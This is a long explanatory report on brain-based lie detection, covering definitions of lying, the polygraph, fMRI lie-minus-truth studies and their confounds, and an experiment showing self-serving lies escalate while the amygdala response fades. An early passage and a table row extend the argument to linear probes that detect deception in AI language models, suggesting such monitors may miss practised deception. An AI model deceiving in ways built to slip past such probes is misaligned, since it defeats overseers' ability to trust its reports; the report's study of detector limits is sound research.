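# Neural habituation to dishonesty and the limits of brain-based lie detection

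## Why lying might be visible in the brain

Brain-based lie detection is the attempt to tell from a person's brain activity whether they are lying. Research using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen, dates from about 2001. The approach is appealing because people are poor at spotting liars by watching and listening to them, and the older polygraph records sweat and pulse rather than activity in the brain, where the lying happens.

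Other studies follow people who lie repeatedly for their own gain, and some find that their emotional response fades as the lies accumulate. If that holds generally, a test that relies on such a response will do worst on the liars in whom it has faded, who may be the practised ones or those who see nothing wrong in what they are doing. The same doubt applies to linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to detect deception from the internal activity of AI language models.

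### What counts as a lie

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying. The traditional definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) starts from, has four conditions: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else, and intends them to believe it.

On the traditional definition, a statement does not have to be false to be a lie. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner under interrogation says that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He has lied, because he thinks he is misleading the guards, but the comrade really is there. Conversely, someone who sincerely says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction is not lying, even if there are none. So even a perfect lie detector could show only whether speakers believe what they say, and it would clear an honest witness who had identified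 the wrong man.

People can also deceive with true statements. John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but leaves out that she had a date with him last night. On the traditional definition, Mary is trying to deceive John but is not lying. Some philosophers would still call her answer a lie. Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, gives the more usual view that lies are explicit assertions of something the speaker believes to be false. Mary is a difficult case for a lie detector because she is hiding something and may well be nervous about it, yet says nothing untrue.

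A lie told with good motives is still a lie. A husband who praises a dress he finds ugly is lying, and so is someone hiding Jews who tells the Gestapo there are none in the house, though most people would think the second lie was right. In this report, endorsed deception means deception that the deceiver considers justified, and practised deception means deception that a person has rehearsed or that a model has learned in training.

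Laboratory studies distinguish instructed lies, which the experimenter asks for, from chosen lies, which the participant decides to tell, usually for money. Instructed lies do not clearly fit the traditional definition of lying, because it is not obvious whom the participant means to deceive. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for American judges, similarly notes that participants who lie on instruction are "doing what they should be doing."

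### Emotion and the polygraph

No bodily response is unique to lying, according to a central finding of *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the polygraph that a National Research Council committee of scientists carried out for the US government. No known brain response is unique to lying either. Every detector therefore measures something that tends to accompany lying. To infer a lie from that measurement, the lie must produce a particular mental state, the state must produce a response, the instrument must detect that response, and nothing else in the situation may produce the same one, which is the requirement that causes most of the problems.

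Emotion may accompany lying. The psychologist William Marston found in 1917 that blood pressure rose when people lied, and he attributed the rise to fear. Later writers attributed it to the threat of punishment, a conflict between the habit of answering honestly and the wish to hide something, or a conditioned unease that people acquire as they learn the consequences of lying while growing up. The polygraph is based on this idea and records heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating.

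People differ widely in how strongly their bodies react, so an examiner learns little from a single response and has to compare responses to different questions. In the control question test, the examiner mixes irrelevant questions, such as the person's name, with relevant questions about the matter under investigation and control questions about a common misdeed, such as stealing from an employer, that most people have committed and will deny. In theory, a guilty person reacts most strongly to the relevant questions, while an innocent person reacts at least as strongly to the control questions as to the relevant ones.

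A polygraph can mistake a truthful person's distress for a sign of lying. The committee gives the example of a weapons scientist who has never spied for anyone. A question about espionage may well upset him more than one about petty theft, because the accusation is so much worse. People who have been falsely accused in the past may react in the same way. The committee still found that, on specific incidents and with people untrained in beating the test, the polygraph could separate lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". It doubted whether this accuracy would survive countermeasures, meaning anything a person does to spoil the test.

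The concealed information test, which the psychologist David Lykken devised in 1959, looks for signs of recognition and doesn't rely on any emotion peculiar to lying. The examiner asks how much money the thief took and reads out five sums, only one of them correct. The five should sound alike to an innocent person, so the correct sum will draw the strongest response about one time in five. The probability that an innocent person will, by chance, respond most strongly to the correct detail on five such questions in a row is (1/5)⁵, or 0.00032, roughly one in three thousand.

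The concealed information test relies on the orienting response, the turn of attention towards something new or personally significant, as when people hear their own name across a noisy party. The person being tested does not have to answer the questions. Because the test detects knowledge, an innocent bystander who saw the crime would fail it, and an examiner who does not know the facts of the crime cannot write the questions.

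### Effort

The other main account is that lying takes mental effort. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (Walczyk, Igou and colleagues, 2013) describes lying in three steps. First, a question brings the truth to mind, usually automatically. Next, the person decides to lie, and from then on has to hold the truth back. Finally, the person has to construct an answer that is plausible and does not contradict what the listener already knows. Someone who answers honestly can mostly stop after the first step.

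Response times support this. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying*, by Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, pooled 21 studies with 792 participants and consistently found that people took longer to lie than to tell the truth. Familiar truths also interfere more with lying. In experiments that Walczyk and colleagues review, people had the most difficulty lying about truths they had practised, much as readers struggle to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue.

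*Catching a Deceiver in the Act* (2016) gives one reason to prefer mental effort to emotion as a cue to lying. Truthful people are often tense under questioning too, whereas extra mental load may occur only in liars. The second claim is uncertain, because an honest witness trying to remember an ordinary day months ago is also working hard, while a liar with a prepared story may not be.

### First lies, rehearsed lies and justified lies

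Both accounts predict a detectable response to a first, unprepared lie, but they differ on its size. If fear of punishment drives the response, a lie about a murder should produce a large one and a lie about a playing card hardly any, which would make laboratory lies a poor guide to serious ones. If effort drives it, the stakes should matter less, because inventing a story on the spot takes effort whatever the story is about.

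Rehearsal is a problem for the effort account, as Walczyk and colleagues acknowledge. Someone with a prepared lie only has to remember to lie rather than decide to, and recall an answer rather than construct one, which takes less effort. A story that someone has told fifty times might come to mind as readily as the truth does, leaving very little extra effort to detect.

The emotion account's prediction is less clear here. Emotional responses generally weaken with repetition, so a lie told often ought to upset the teller less. But rehearsing a story at home is not the same as telling it in a police interview, and the fear of getting caught could outlast any amount of preparation. The response should fade most surely when the person has repeatedly lied to someone who might find out, and gotten away with it.

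On the emotion account, how visible a lie is when the speaker thinks it justified depends on which emotion produces the signal. If it is guilt, the lie should leave little trace. If it is fear, the lie may still be visible, since a householder with the Gestapo at the door can be fully convinced that her lie is right and still be terrified. A white lie about a dress involves neither emotion and should be close to invisible. On the effort account, the speaker's approval should matter much less, because the truth still comes to mind and she still has to withhold it. The decision might take her a little less effort, since Walczyk and colleagues cite evidence that having to decide whether to lie adds to the load. So a fresh lie told with a clear conscience should escape a detector of guilt and still show up on a detector of effort. These are deductions from the two accounts, not findings.

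### What a scan measures

Neurons store little oxygen or sugar, so when a patch of brain works harder, the blood vessels send it more fresh blood. Over several seconds, the proportion of oxygen-carrying haemoglobin in that patch rises. Haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen weakens the scanner's signal, so the arrival of fresh blood strengthens it. The signal is called blood-oxygen-level-dependent, or BOLD. The scanner's software divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and each voxel's reading reflects the blood supply to thousands or millions of neurons.

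The change in brain activity is small and noisy, so experimenters average many trials of the same kind. To study lying this way, they need many lies from the same person, but the signal may shrink as that person keeps lying.

What most studies report is a lie-minus-truth contrast. For each voxel the researchers calculate

contrast = average BOLD signal on lie trials − average BOLD signal on truth trials

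and a positive value means more activity during the lies. The subtraction removes whatever the two kinds of trial have in common, such as reading the question. It keeps every difference between them. If participants lied with a button they seldom pressed and told the truth with one they pressed all the time, the effect of the rare button would be in the contrast too.

Testing many voxels also produces false positives. A voxel with no real effect still passes the usual 5% test one time in twenty, so among 20,000 such voxels about 1,000 would pass by chance. Researchers can correct for this, but the correction makes them miss weak effects that are real. Alternatively, they can choose a small region of interest in advance and test it on its own. For the emotion account, the natural choice is the amygdala, a pair of small structures that respond strongly, but not only, to emotional events. For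 the effort account, it is the parts of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, that help people hold back a ready answer.

Inferring a particular mental process from activity in a brain region is called reverse inference. It is unreliable because the same region can be active during other processes, just as a pulse can race for reasons other than fear.

Habituation, or adaptation, is a weakening of the response to something repeated. A photograph of a frightened face or a badly injured body typically triggers a response in the amygdala, and by the tenth showing the response is smaller. An experiment on repeated self-serving lies reported a similar decline in the amygdala, along with escalation, meaning that a person's lies grew larger over repeated opportunities.

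Polygraph researchers have long been familiar with the idea that responses weaken with repetition. In 1977, Gershon Ben-Shakhar proposed that this happens separately for relevant and neutral items, so the response to a relevant item falls with the number of relevant items before it, regardless of how many neutral items come in between. The National Research Council committee concluded that, as a result, the concealed information test may be most likely to miss the best-prepared examinees.

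A decline in brain activity over repeated lies is ambiguous. It may mean that the person got bored in the scanner, and researchers need a run of repeated truthful answers to rule that out. If the activity declines in a region involved in control, the lie has probably become easier to tell, which doesn't mean the person feels less bad about telling it.

### How to score a detector

Sensitivity is the share of liars a test flags, and specificity is the share of truth-tellers it clears. The National Academies manual illustrates both with an imaginary study of pain. Researchers touch 1,000 people with a hot rod, and 900 show a certain pattern of brain activity. When they touch the same people with a rod at room temperature, 50 show it. As a test for pain, the pattern has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

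Both numbers depend on where the tester sets the threshold. A lower threshold catches more liars but also accuses more honest people. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random liar above a random truth-teller. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In the polygraph experiments that the National Research Council committee analysed, the median was 0.86, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.81 to 0.91. At 0.86, the detector would score the truth-teller higher about one time in seven. The committee thought accuracy was lower in the field. The chance that a flagged person is lying also depends on the base rate, which is how common lying is among the people tested.

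Five kinds of study bear on whether brain scans, or their counterparts for language models, can find a lie.

| Kind of study | What researchers do | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie-minus-truth scans | Compare brain activity during lies, mostly instructed ones, with activity during truthful answers | Which regions differ on average across a group | Whether the lying itself makes the difference |
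| Repeated chosen lies | Let people lie for gain over many trials and follow the response | Whether the response falls, and whether the lies grow | Which feeling or thought has weakened |
| Rehearsed or approved lies | Compare them with fresh lies, or with lies the speaker disapproves of | Whether practice or approval shrinks the signal | What years of practice or deep conviction would do |
| Classification of individuals | Use a scan to sort single people, or single answers, into lies and truths | Sensitivity and specificity for that group and task | Accuracy when the stakes are real or people use countermeasures |
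| Probes on language models | Train a classifier on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text | How well the probe separates honest from deceptive text, often as an AUROC | Whether it catches deception unlike its training examples |

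## Brain scans that compare lies with truthful answers

Most fMRI studies of lying subtract brain activity during truthful answers from activity during lies that participants were told to tell. These lies are usually trivial. *fMRI Lie Detection* (Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2014) describes an early study in which each participant received two playing cards, then admitted to having one and denied having the other. In a mock-theft study, participants took either a ring or a watch and put it in a locker. In the scanner they denied taking each item, so one denial was a lie and the other was true.

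### Lying about a number

In *fMRI investigation of the cognitive structure of the Concealed Information Test*, by Hakun, Seelig and colleagues (2008), three women in their mid-twenties each secretly wrote down a number from 3 to 8 and kept the paper in their pocket. An examiner then asked each woman about the numbers 1 to 9, and she practised denying that she had written her number.

In the scanner, the participant saw the numbers one at a time with the question "Do you have the number (X)?" and pressed a button for yes or no. Each number appeared five times, for a total of 45 questions in about eleven minutes. She answered no every time, so her five answers about the number in her pocket were lies. The researchers excluded the questions about 1, 2 and 9 because she knew from the start that she could not have picked those numbers. That left 25 truthful answers to compare with the five lies.

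In all three women, several prefrontal and parietal regions were more active during the lies. The pattern resembled the one the same laboratory had found in 40 people in two earlier card experiments.

Using the same button for lies and truths avoids the rare-button problem, which Farah and colleagues found in another data set. But the one number the woman lies about is also the only one she chose, wrote down and has in her pocket, so the subtraction cannot separate the effect of the lie from the effect of the choice.

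### Which regions recur

Farah and colleagues pooled the published results to see whether studies with different tasks found activity in the same parts of the brain. They included fMRI studies of healthy young adults that had searched the whole brain and reported group results, and they counted each data set once. This gave 23 studies with 28 lie-minus-truth contrasts. From these they took 321 activation peaks, the points where activity differed most.

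The meta-analysis used activation likelihood estimation, which tests whether activation peaks from different studies fall close together more often than they would by chance. It found such clusters on both sides of the brain in the dorsolateral (upper) and ventrolateral (lower) prefrontal cortex. It also found them in the medial superior frontal cortex, near the midline; the inferior parietal lobule, towards the back and side; and the anterior insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the frontal lobe.

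These regions fit the view that lying takes effort, since much of this network also helps people hold things in mind, direct attention and suppress a ready answer. Farah and colleagues do not name the amygdala among them, but this is weak evidence against an emotional response, because people have little reason to be upset about denying that they hold a playing card. Lying about a theft, even a pretend one, may be different. In the mock-theft experiment of *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, false claims raised activity in the right amygdala and the inferior frontal gyrus, a part of the lower prefrontal cortex.

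No region was active in all or nearly all of the studies. Farah and colleagues suggest that differences in tasks, scanner strength, numbers of participants and trials, and statistical thresholds may all have contributed to the variation. The kind of lie also matters. In *The Neural Correlates of Identity Faking and Concealment*, Ding, Du and colleagues (2012) had people either hide their own name or claim someone else's. Hiding their name activated the right insula and both inferior frontal gyri, while claiming a false one activated a different set of regions. In *Lying about the Valence of Affective Pictures*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2010) instructed 13 men to lie about whether pictures were pleasant or unpleasant, and found that the pattern of activity depended on which kind of picture they lied about. According to *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information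 Test*, even studies with similar procedures have failed to fully replicate one another, although most find extra prefrontal activity.

There is some overlap, but it is loose, and it shows only where the activation peaks are. If the lie was also the special item in most of the 23 studies, pooling them would produce a consistent map of how the brain responds to special items.

### The same activity without a lie

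Hakun and colleagues tested this on the same three women. After the lying task, the women saw the same numbers on the same schedule, but they only had to pay attention, without answering a question or pressing a button. The chosen number still raised activity in the prefrontal and parietal regions, and the researchers called the pattern "virtually identical" to the one during lying.

In another version, the screen asked whether each number was greater than 10, and the women always answered no, which was true. In two of the women, the response to the chosen number mostly disappeared outside the left inferior frontal gyrus. In the third, it persisted in every region. The researchers had expected the pattern to survive this change as well. One explanation is that the arithmetic question drew attention away from the number's special status, which would fit the idea that the scans were picking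 up attention.

The experiment has obvious weaknesses. It included only three people, and the researchers used a lenient threshold for each person's scan, without correcting for the number of voxels they tested. The lying task also always came first, so the women may have stayed in a lying frame of mind while they watched. Hakun and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that a lingering frame of mind should have affected the arithmetic version too, and in two women it didn't. That is a reasonable reply, though an arithmetic question might break the frame of mind where silent watching would not. No Lie MRI, a company that sold brain-scan lie detection, partly funded the work, but the main result was unhelpful to its business.

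In *fMRI-activation patterns in the detection of concealed information rely on memory-related effects*, Gamer, Klimecki and colleagues (2009) removed lying from the experiment. Participants memorised certain banknotes and playing cards. In the scanner they repeatedly saw these items mixed with eight irrelevant ones, and pressed the same button to acknowledge each item. The task included no questions that they could answer truthfully or falsely.

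The memorised items nevertheless produced a stronger response than the irrelevant ones in the inferior frontal regions on both sides, the right supramarginal gyrus (part of the inferior parietal lobule) and the supplementary motor area. Gamer's team attributes this to memory retrieval, and suggests that the response depends on how deeply a person processed the item when learning it. Farah and colleagues note that earlier studies had linked the same prefrontal and insular areas to instructed lies.

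This is stronger evidence than the number experiment, because there was no earlier lying task whose effects could have carried over. Memory alone can produce a difference in the same brain areas as the difference between denying one's own card and denying a stranger's card, so that difference is not evidence that lying adds a response of its own. Lying about a remembered card could still add to the memory response. Farah and colleagues think that attention and memory confounds of this kind affect many of the studies in their own meta-analysis.

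Some honest answers take as much effort as lies, which makes the two hard to tell apart in brain scans. Farah and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who tended to cheat for money showed extra activity in control regions both when they cheated and when they behaved honestly. A lie detector that looked for this activity would have wrongly classed their honest behavior as lying.

### Reverse inference

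The standard experiment starts with lying and observes the brain. A lie detector has to go the other way, from the brain to the lie, and that step is a reverse inference. Written out, the argument is:

1. When people lie, region X becomes more active.
2. Region X became more active when this person answered.
3. So this person was lying.

Activity in a brain region that becomes active during lying does not prove that a person is lying. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* repeats the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack's point that such an inference is deductively valid only if the region becomes active in no other circumstances. Known brain regions do not meet this condition, since each takes part in many mental processes, and each process engages many regions.

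Of course, a detector can be useful without being deductively valid. We might only want activity in region X to make a lie more likely. Bayes' rule tells us by how much:

P(lie | active) = P(active | lie) × P(lie) ÷ [P(active | lie) × P(lie) + P(active | truth) × P(truth)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a person's answers are lies, and that region X is active during 80% of lies and 20% of truthful answers. An answer that activates region X is then 80% likely to be a lie. If the truthful answers concern things the person remembers well, and these activate the region 60% of the time, that probability drops to 57%. If they activate it 80% of the time, the probability is 50%, the same as without the scan, even though lies activate the region as often as before.

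Inferring a lie from brain activity therefore depends on P(active | truth), the probability that a region is active when a person answers truthfully. Researchers measure it in the laboratory with truthful answers that are typically about a card the participant has never held or a number she did not pick, whereas a truthful answer in a police interview may be about a dead friend. They cannot estimate the probability for police interviews by repeating the laboratory experiment.

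Brain scans have also been used to support the theory that lying takes effort. Early researchers found that prefrontal regions that help people hold back responses were more active during lies than during truthful answers, and concluded that holding back the truth was central to lying. They may well be right, and liars' slower responses are further evidence for this. But the brain activity cannot establish it, because the same regions also respond when people see a banknote they remember and are not lying about.

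One way around the problem is to disturb a brain region and see whether this impairs lying. In *Effects of Online Single Pulse Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, 15 volunteers lied and told the truth about playing cards while a magnetic pulse briefly interfered with part of the brain. A pulse to the parietal cortex 240 milliseconds after the card appeared slowed lies relative to truthful answers, while pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex had no detectable effect. This gives some support to a parietal role in lying, but none to a role for the prefrontal region that features prominently in the scans. The experiment is small and preliminary, though, and the parietal pulse may have disturbed the process of picking out the relevant card.

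### Lying or selfishness

Some researchers study chosen lies instead. Unfortunately, these introduce a confound of their own, because people who lie for money are also being selfish.

Sun, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Unfolding the Spatial and Temporal Neural Processing of Making Dishonest Choices*, had 25 female students in Shanghai play an investment game. On each round the student could repay an investor the proposed share or secretly repay less. The computer exposed underpayments half the time. An exposed underpayment earned her nothing, and an unnoticed one earned her more than repaying the proposed share. Underpaying produced more activity in the anterior insula and in the striatum, a deep structure that responds to expected rewards. But a student who underpays is being greedy and taking a risk as well as being dishonest, and Sun and colleagues say they did not try to separate the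 self-serving intention from the risk. She also makes no false statement, so on the traditional definition she has not lied.

*The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions* has a cleverer design, in which participants could deceive by telling the truth if they expected the other player not to believe it. It concludes that brain activity can reveal the intention to deceive behind a true message. A signal that followed intention rather than literal truth would be very useful, since it might catch people like Mary, who misled John about Valentino without saying anything false. But a player who bluffs with the truth is also trying to win and thinking hard about what the other player believes, and an honest player may do less of both.

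*Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (Lee, Niu and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful attempt to separate brain activity due to lying from activity with other causes. The researchers recruited 40 volunteers at Peking University and analysed 33, excluding seven who had made nearly the same choice every time in at least one of two games. In both games, the participant saw two ways of dividing money with another person. The first might give the participant $10 and the other person $7, and the second might reverse the amounts. The other person had to choose between them without seeing the amounts, relying on a message from the participant.

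The games differed only in their messages. In the deception game, the participant had to send a message such as "Option A will earn you more money than B", which was either true or false. In the control game, the message was a request, such as "I prefer that you choose option A", which cannot be false in the same way. Participants could steer the other person towards the selfish option in either game, but only the deception game required a lie to do it. They seemed to care about the difference, recommending the selfish option 54.6% of the time when it meant lying and 61.9% of the time when it didn't.

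Lee and colleagues then trained a classifier on whole-brain activity from the deception game. They trained it on 32 people, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until everyone had been left out once. When they averaged each person's lies into one image and truths into another, the classifier told the two images apart for 26 of the 33 people (78.8%). It did much worse on single answers, with an AUROC of 0.566.

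Lee and colleagues next ran this deception classifier on the control game, where nobody was lying. It separated selfish from generous choices for 23 of 33 people (69.7%). On single choices, its AUROC was 0.554, almost the same as for lies. When given a mixture of lies from one game and selfish but honest choices from the other, the classifier did no better than chance at telling them apart.

The researchers describe performance in the two games as statistically indistinguishable. With 33 people that is a weak claim, because only a large difference would be likely to show up. Concluding that the classifier detected only selfishness would therefore go too far. Its failure on the mixture is more damaging, because a lie detector needs to make that kind of distinction.

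To repair the classifier, Lee and colleagues changed the weights it gives to voxels. The classifier multiplies the activity in each voxel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Call the list of weights b. Call c the list showing how strongly activity in each voxel goes with selfish choices in the control game. The correction is

new b = b − k × [(c · b) ÷ (c · c)] × c

where the dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding up the products. The number k sets the strength of the correction, and the researchers tuned it so that the classifier could no longer predict selfishness in people it had not seen.

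An example with two voxels shows how the correction works. Let b be (2, 1), let c be (1, 1), and set k to 1. Then c · b is 3 and c · c is 2, so the correction subtracts 1.5 from each weight and leaves (0.5, −0.5). A selfish choice that raises both voxels equally now has no effect on the score, but a lie that raises the first voxel more than the second still increases it. Deleting the voxels that respond to selfishness would have removed both voxels, and the lie signal with them. Lee and colleagues tried deletion and two other methods, and all three removed the selfishness signal only by losing accuracy on lies.

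After the correction, the classifier's scores had almost no correlation with selfish choices in the control game, and its AUROC on single lies barely changed, from 0.566 to 0.560. On the mixture of lies and selfish honest choices, it reached 0.533. The scans therefore seem to contain some signal that goes with lying and not with selfishness, though 0.533 is only slightly better than chance.

The signal that remains after the correction may not reflect lying itself either. Lee and colleagues point out that only the deception game gives people a reason to consider whether a message is true, so the signal could come from doing so. It could also come from concern about how one appears to others. In the researchers' analysis of separate regions, activity in the left occipital pole, which handles vision, no longer predicted lies after the correction, but activity in the superior frontal gyrus still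 did.

### When a correlate is enough

Defenders of brain-based lie detection can accept nearly all of this and reply that a test does not have to measure the thing it detects. Lee and colleagues give the example of pregnancy tests, which measure a hormone that some cancers also raise, yet are very accurate in the general population. If lying usually takes extra effort, attention or memory, a scan that detects these might identify liars well even if nobody knows what the activity represents. In *Polygraphy and Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Lie Detection*, Langleben, Hakun and Seelig (2021), several of whom had worked on the number experiment, argue that some laboratory studies have reported accuracy above 90%, which compares well with the polygraph.

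The argument is right in principle, and it explains why confounds alone do not settle whether a detector could work. But a correlate that is reliable in one population may not be in another. Pregnancy tests, for example, do poorly among patients whose illness raises the hormone they detect. An innocent suspect is more like those patients than like the average person. She has heard about the crime for hours, she may remember the victim vividly, and answering honestly may take her a great deal of effort. We can infer very little about how her scan would look from the 25 truthful answers about unchosen numbers.

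Another option is to test for memory directly instead of treating it as a nuisance. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* suggests that an interrogator could show a suspect a picture of the crime scene in the scanner and look for signs that he has been there before. The concealed information test uses the same logic, and the findings of Gamer and colleagues help here. According to *Memory detection using fMRI*, details of a crime reliably activate a network of inferior frontal, medial frontal and temporal-parietal regions. However, the test cannot establish whether a witness is telling the truth about what he remembers.

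The correlate a detector uses also determines which lies it will miss. A detector that relies on selfishness, as the uncorrected classifier partly did, should have trouble detecting lies that benefit someone else at the speaker's expense. Lee and colleagues could not test such lies, because every false message in their deception game favoured the sender.

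## The experiment on repeated self-serving lies and the amygdala

Lie-minus-truth studies average a person's lies together, so they can't show whether the brain's response changes between the first lie and the fiftieth. In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016) gave people 60 chances in a row to lie for money. When lying earned them money, people told bigger lies over time, and in the scans the amygdala appeared to respond less and less to a lie of a given size.

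The theory is that an unpleasant feeling normally holds people back from lying. The researchers cite a 1964 study in which students given a drug that dampens bodily arousal were twice as likely to cheat on an exam as students given a placebo. If repeated lying dampens the emotional response, the restraint should weaken without any drug, and the lies should get bigger. Goode (2016), in *Why Big Liars Often Start Out as Small Ones*, quotes the senior author, Tali Sharot, comparing the effect to a new perfume, which the wearer can no longer smell after a month.

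### The penny-jar task

The researchers recruited 58 people at University College London, mostly in their early twenties, and analysed data from 55. Of these, 25 did the task in an fMRI scanner and 30 in ordinary testing cubicles. Each met an actor posing as another participant.

The participant played the Advisor and the actor played the Estimator. On each trial the Advisor saw a large photograph of a glass jar full of pennies for three seconds, then typed advice on how much money it held, to the nearest pound. The Estimator would supposedly see a smaller photograph for one second, read the advice, and submit an estimate on behalf of both. The jars held between £15 and £35.

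The experimenter first told both players that they would each earn more if the estimates were accurate. The Advisor then learned privately that the real rules would change from block to block and that the Estimator would still believe the original ones. In one block, the Advisor earned more the further the Estimator overshot, while the Estimator earned more for being accurate, so Advisors could gain at their partner's expense by inflating the number. In another, both players earned more for overshooting. In a third, the Estimator earned more for overshooting but the Advisor earned more for accuracy, so lying would cost the Advisor money. The remaining block was an honest baseline in which both players earned more for accuracy.

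Each block showed 30 jars twice, for a total of 60 trials, and the order of the blocks varied from person to person. Because the same jars came up in every block, the researchers could use the baseline to estimate how much each person really thought was in each jar:

dishonesty = advice about a jar − the same person's average advice about that jar in the baseline block

*How the brain adapts to dishonesty* (Garrett, 2017), a set of slides for a talk, gives the example of someone whose honest advice is £20 and who later says £25, which counts as £5 of dishonesty. With this method, the experimenter doesn't have to tell anyone to lie or ask anyone to confess. These chosen lies fit the traditional definition better than instructed ones because the Advisor sends a number he thinks is false and wants his partner to believe it.

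However, the score for a single trial is rough. Someone who guesses £20 on one look and £23 on another would score £3 of dishonesty without lying. Such errors should cancel out when averaged over many trials.

The researchers also had to make sure people were not just getting used to the money. If a £5 gain becomes less exciting after a while, people might tell bigger lies to make up for it. So the researchers told participants that the reward would vary at random from trial to trial, and never revealed what it was or how a trial had turned out. They also said that one randomly chosen trial would decide everyone's pay. In reality there was no Estimator, and they paid all participants a fixed amount.

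### Whether the lies grew

To measure escalation, the researchers fitted a line through each person's dishonesty over the 60 trials and tested whether the average slope was above zero. The t statistic in the table is the average slope divided by its standard error, after adjusting for people's initial dishonesty and whether they were in the scanner. The p value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were no trend.

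| Who gains if the Estimator overshoots | Average dishonesty | Trend over the block |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor gains, Estimator loses | £7.11 | Lies grew (t = 3.38, p = 0.001) |
| Both gain | £12.84 | Lies grew (t = 2.25, p = 0.03) |
| Estimator gains, Advisor loses | −£0.16 | No growth (t = −0.27, p = 0.79) |

People lied most when the lie also helped their partner, and hardly at all when it would cost them money. Average dishonesty across all 55 people rose fairly steadily from trial to trial through the block. Its correlation with trial number was 0.66 when only the Advisor gained and 0.83 when both gained. Averaging over 55 people smooths out most individual variation, so these correlations make the escalation look steadier than it was in any one person. Engelmann and Fehr (2016), in *The slippery slope of dishonesty*, a commentary in the same journal, call the increase "small but gradual".

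The advisors' lies also stayed well below the maximum possible. Advisors could enter anything up to £99, which would have overstated even the fullest jar by £64, and their average lie was a small fraction of that. Reeck and Dan Ariely, who was one of the experimenters, note in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (2025) that the experiment did not establish that people ever reach constant, maximal cheating.

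The lack of escalation when lying cost the Advisor money is hard to interpret, because people weren't lying in that block, so there was nothing to escalate. Garrett and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up outside the scanner with 25 new people. In some blocks a lie raised the Advisor's pay and left the Estimator's unchanged, and in others it did the reverse. They also included blocks in which the profitable lie was an underestimate, so that a general drift towards bigger numbers would not be mistaken for growing dishonesty.

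Self-serving lies grew again (t = 4.53, p < 0.001), whether they were over- or underestimates. People also lied for their partner's benefit, but at a roughly constant rate, with no significant growth (t = 1.62, p = 0.12). The difference between the two kinds of lie was significant (p = 0.01). This is good evidence against boredom or fatigue as the cause of escalation, since both kinds of block were equally long and dull.

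The follow-up also revealed a problem with the main experiment. At the end, the researchers told participants that their partner had been an actor and asked whether they had suspected it. Ten of the 35 people tested said yes, and the researchers excluded them. The main experiment had used a looser check, which removed only one person from the scanned group for suspicion. If suspicion was as common there, about seven of the 25 people in the scanner may have doubted that anyone was reading their advice, in which case they were not really lying. Seven could be too high, because some of the ten may only have remembered being suspicious once they knew the answer. The escalation held up in the follow-up after the stricter exclusions, but the brain results come only from the main experiment, so this objection still applies to them.

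Participants did not seem to plan the escalation. When the researchers asked the main group to describe their strategy for the self-serving block, 71% of those who gave a usable answer said they had overestimated, 18% said they had tried to be accurate, and nobody mentioned gradually raising their numbers. But when the follow-up group could tick any number of strategies from a list, 44% included gradual escalation for the self-serving blocks, so perhaps some people recognise the strategy when they see it.

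The participants seemed to know that they were lying. The researchers asked 15 of them how much they had lied, and Garrett reports that their answers about the last trial did not differ significantly from the true amounts. A check on so few people could easily miss a modest error, but it is evidence against the possibility that they had come to believe their inflated numbers, in which case the later ones would no longer have been lies.

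### Does the same lie produce a smaller response later?

The researchers chose a region of interest in advance. They used Neurosynth, an automated synthesis of 11,406 brain-imaging studies, to find voxels whose activation was selectively associated with the word "emotion" in published articles. Most of the resulting region was in the amygdala. When they repeated the main analyses using only the amygdala voxels, they got similar results.

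Habituation is simple to measure when the stimulus stays the same, as when someone sees the same frightened face repeatedly. In the penny-jar task, the lies were getting bigger, so the total amygdala response might stay flat even if the response to each pound of dishonesty was falling. The researchers therefore looked for a response that depended on both the size of the lie and its position in the block.

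They gave each trial a weight equal to the number of trials left, including the current one, divided by 100. The first trial had a weight of 0.60, the second 0.59, and the last 0.01. They multiplied this weight by the dishonesty on the trial and called the result time-weighted dishonesty. Suppose a woman overstates one jar by £5 on trial 5 and another by £5 on trial 50. The first overstatement would have a weight of 0.56 and the second 0.11.

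- On trial 5 the weight is 0.56, and 0.56 × 5 = 2.8.
- On trial 50 the weight is 0.11, and 0.11 × 5 = 0.55.

On this scale, the £5 lie on trial 50 counts about as much as a £1 lie on trial 5. If her amygdala has adapted, its response should follow these weighted numbers more closely than the raw ones.

The researchers fitted a model of the following form to each person's scan:

signal = a + b × weight + c × dishonesty + d × (weight × dishonesty)

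The b term accounts for any steady rise or fall over the block, and the c term accounts for any constant response to the size of the lie. A positive d means that an extra pound of dishonesty came with more signal early in the block than late. The estimate of d reflects only what the other terms could not explain.

Across the 25 people, d was positive in the block where the Advisor gained at the Estimator's expense (t = 2.36, p = 0.027). It was not positive in the block where lying would have cost the Advisor money (t = −1.93, p = 0.066), and the difference between the blocks was significant (p = 0.007). A general loss of attention should lower the signal throughout, but the effect of time alone was close to zero, so loss of attention does not readily explain the result.

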